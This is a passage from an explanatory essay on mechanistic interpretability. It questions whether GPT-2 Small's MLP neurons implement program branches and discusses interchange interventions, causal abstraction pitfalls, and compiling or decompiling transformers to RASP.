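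The larger difference is that a mask selects one of two values, whereas an MLP adds every neuron's output to the same vector. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, each with its own gate. For the whole layer to act like a masked branch, large groups of neurons would have to open and close together, with one group shut whenever the other is open. In GPT-2 Small, about two of the seven consensus neurons are still active when N2123 fires.

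A GELU neuron also takes its condition and its value from the same number, so we can't change one without changing the other. SwiGLU separates them, but its gate scales the signal as well as passing or blocking it. A mixture-of-experts layer that runs one expert per token is much closer to a program branch, because its router selects a whole block of neurons at once.

### Why frequent patterns are not a program

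The March preprint contains a second piece of pseudocode, based on eight neurons in the same layer. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are 256 possible patterns. Balogh looked for patterns that are more common among "barely nonlinear" tokens (those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of residual size) than among the quarter of tokens with the smallest residuals.

The pattern in which only N2821 fires is 41 times as common in the first group. Tokens with this pattern include "a", "and" and "is", so Balogh's rule applies a "function-word correction" when N2821 fires and the other seven don't. A second rule adds N2600 and covers subject pronouns, with an enrichment of 14. A third adds N1829 and covers function words in past-tense stories, with an enrichment of 18. All other tokens get a "linear default".

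An enrichment of 41 is strong evidence of an association. Among tokens from the two groups, about 97% of those with the first pattern are barely nonlinear (calculated). But the ratio doesn't show how many tokens have the pattern. If it occurred in 4.1% of the barely nonlinear tokens and 0.1% of the other group, the enrichment would be 41, but the rule would miss 96% of the barely nonlinear tokens. The comparison also leaves out 55% of all tokens, including the most nonlinear ones.

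Even where a rule applies, the label "function-word correction" only identifies the tokens. A program that reproduces the layer would have to return 768 numbers, which also depend on the other 3,064 neurons. The on/off states of these eight neurons explain only 22% of the variance in the output vector's length, a single number. The patterns also don't sort words into separate classes, since "a", "and" and "the" appear in the lists for both the first and third patterns.

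To test whether the patterns amount to a program, one could fit a separate affine map for each pattern that occurs often enough, replace the layer with this table of maps, and measure R² and perplexity on new text. Balogh doesn't report such a test.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter standard for claims that a network carries out a program. Each variable in the program must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must have the same effect as changing the variable. If this holds throughout, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

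The basic test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first stores the sum of the first two at some location. On the input 1, 2, 3 it returns 6. We run it on 4, 5, 6, copy the vector at that location, and insert it into the first run. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and return 12.

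Few networks match a program perfectly, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the program and the network give the same output. A variable may be spread over many neurons, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines swaps for that case.

Passing this test is harder than reading a variable from the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which a trained classifier can find information that has no effect on the output. N2123 seems to be a similar case.

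For a branch, the program might return a if c is true and b otherwise:

| Run | c | a | b | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | true | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Second input | false | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| First input, with c from the second | false | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Neither ordinary run returns 8, so a network can't pass by repeating one of its earlier answers. A feed-forward layer can pass, however. If a and b lie between 0 and 100, and c is 1 for true and 0 for false, two ReLU neurons are enough:

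ReLU(a − 100 · (1 − c)) + ReLU(b − 100 · c)

This layer meets every requirement for a branch except that both neurons run. The condition also has to be definite, because with c = 0.5 the first input gives 0 instead of 3 or 8.

Balogh forced N2123 on, a test close to an interchange intervention, and the result didn't match the pseudocode. In another small experiment, Balogh copied the activity of 20 neurons between prompts about different countries and their capitals, but none of the five attempts transferred the fact. That experiment tested whether the neurons store facts, so it can't show whether they route tokens.

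Swaps can test for a condition in the layer's input only if the pseudocode specifies what each path returns. An instruction such as "reset vocabulary" doesn't predict an exact output, so there is nothing to compare with the network's output after a swap.

### How a false match can pass

To find a variable that is spread over many neurons, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's vector into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should correspond to the program's variables. They swap those coordinates and convert the vector back.

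If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, the test becomes meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task can then match any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input. In their experiments, even language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task that requires naming who receives something. Those models can't do the task, so the maps must have supplied the computation. The proof shows that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that it can be learned from limited data.

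Linear maps can also mislead, though they seem safer because they came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join a direction that only indicates something to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

Suppose a vector has two entries. The first indicates the type of token and has no effect on the output, while the sign of the second decides the output. One input gives (−1, −0.5) and another gives (1, −0.5), so the output is negative for both. Suppose also that the map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the variable for token type. Copying its value from the second input into the first adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), which makes the output positive. The swap seems to show that token type controls the output, even though token type has no effect on it.

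Sutter and colleagues found a realistic example in Llama-3.1-8B. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry from the ones digits, but 18 + 11 doesn't. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81, and they found a two-dimensional part of the model's vector that let them control the answer this way. Removing that part lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently doesn't depend on this "variable", although models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

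The same mistake would be easy to make in GPT-2 Small, because N2123 is a good indicator of token type. A map that combined N2123 with any direction that changes the output could appear to reveal a branch. A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence. Researchers should also check whether removing the supposed variable damages the processing it is meant to control.

Several programs can also fit one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that each did the whole task perfectly. These parts had an average of 536 valid interpretations each as a set of logic gates. When they tested two different algorithms by swapping values, both matched the network perfectly,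 in 159 ways altogether.

In Méloux and colleagues' wider tests, larger networks had more valid explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These were all toy networks, so the numbers may not carry over to language models, though Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. Even if a routing program matched GPT-2 Small well, a smooth function might match it equally well, so researchers would have to test both.

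### Transformers with a program built in

For some transformers we know the program, because someone compiled it into the weights. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations collect information from other positions, as attention does, and others transform each position separately, as an MLP does. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues described in 2023, turns a RASP program into transformer weights.

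A conditional can be very simple in such a model. For whole numbers, two ReLU neurons are enough to return 1 if x is above 5 and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6)

The result is 0 for every whole number up to 5 and 1 from 6 onward. For x = 5.5 it would be 0.5, but a program that works with whole numbers never produces that input. The layer's result is always either 0 or 1 only because its inputs are whole numbers. With continuous inputs, the same two neurons compute a ramp that rises from 0 at x = 5 to 1 at x = 6.

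Compiled transformers could therefore show whether a method for finding routing works. One could apply Balogh's four-step neuron search to a layer with a known branch and to one that computes a smooth function of the same inputs. If the search found consensus and exception neurons in both, finding them in GPT-2 would not be evidence of a branch.

Material for such tests already exists. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, and the attention in these models selects positions instead of blending them. The paper therefore converts compiled transformers into versions with more realistic weights, which would make a fairer test.

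### Programs extracted from trained transformers

Turning a trained transformer back into a program is harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do this for small GPT-2-style models trained on simple tasks with text-like sequences. They rewrite the model as a very long program, then remove every part that doesn't affect the output and replace complicated operations with standard ones where possible. For one model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3.

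They count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model, at every scored position, on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the model also worked on longer inputs than it had seen in training:

| Type of task | Tasks where the model handled longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Tasks where it did not | Programs extracted from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
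| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One extracted program contains a clear condition in the feed-forward layer. The program reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and predicts which symbols may come next. Attention computes the share of each symbol so far, including a start marker. The feed-forward layer then allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

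After the marker and four opening brackets, for example, the marker's share is 0.2 and the opening brackets' share is 0.8. Since 0.8 isn't less than 4 × 0.2, a fifth opening bracket is not allowed. If the fourth bracket had closed the third, the difference would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and another opening bracket would be allowed. This is a yes-or-no test on a quantity that attention has computed, as in the line-breaking example from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

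The extracted program treats the feed-forward layer as one function, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from that function's outputs on sample inputs, so the program doesn't show how the neurons carry out the test. Other programs don't need the layer. The three-line program for finding the most frequent character, for example, only counts symbols with attention and passes the counts to the output.

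Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could become a simple program, because its training data are too varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. One of their programs copies a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same. The copying program uses only attention, so it isn't evidence of branches in feed-forward layers.
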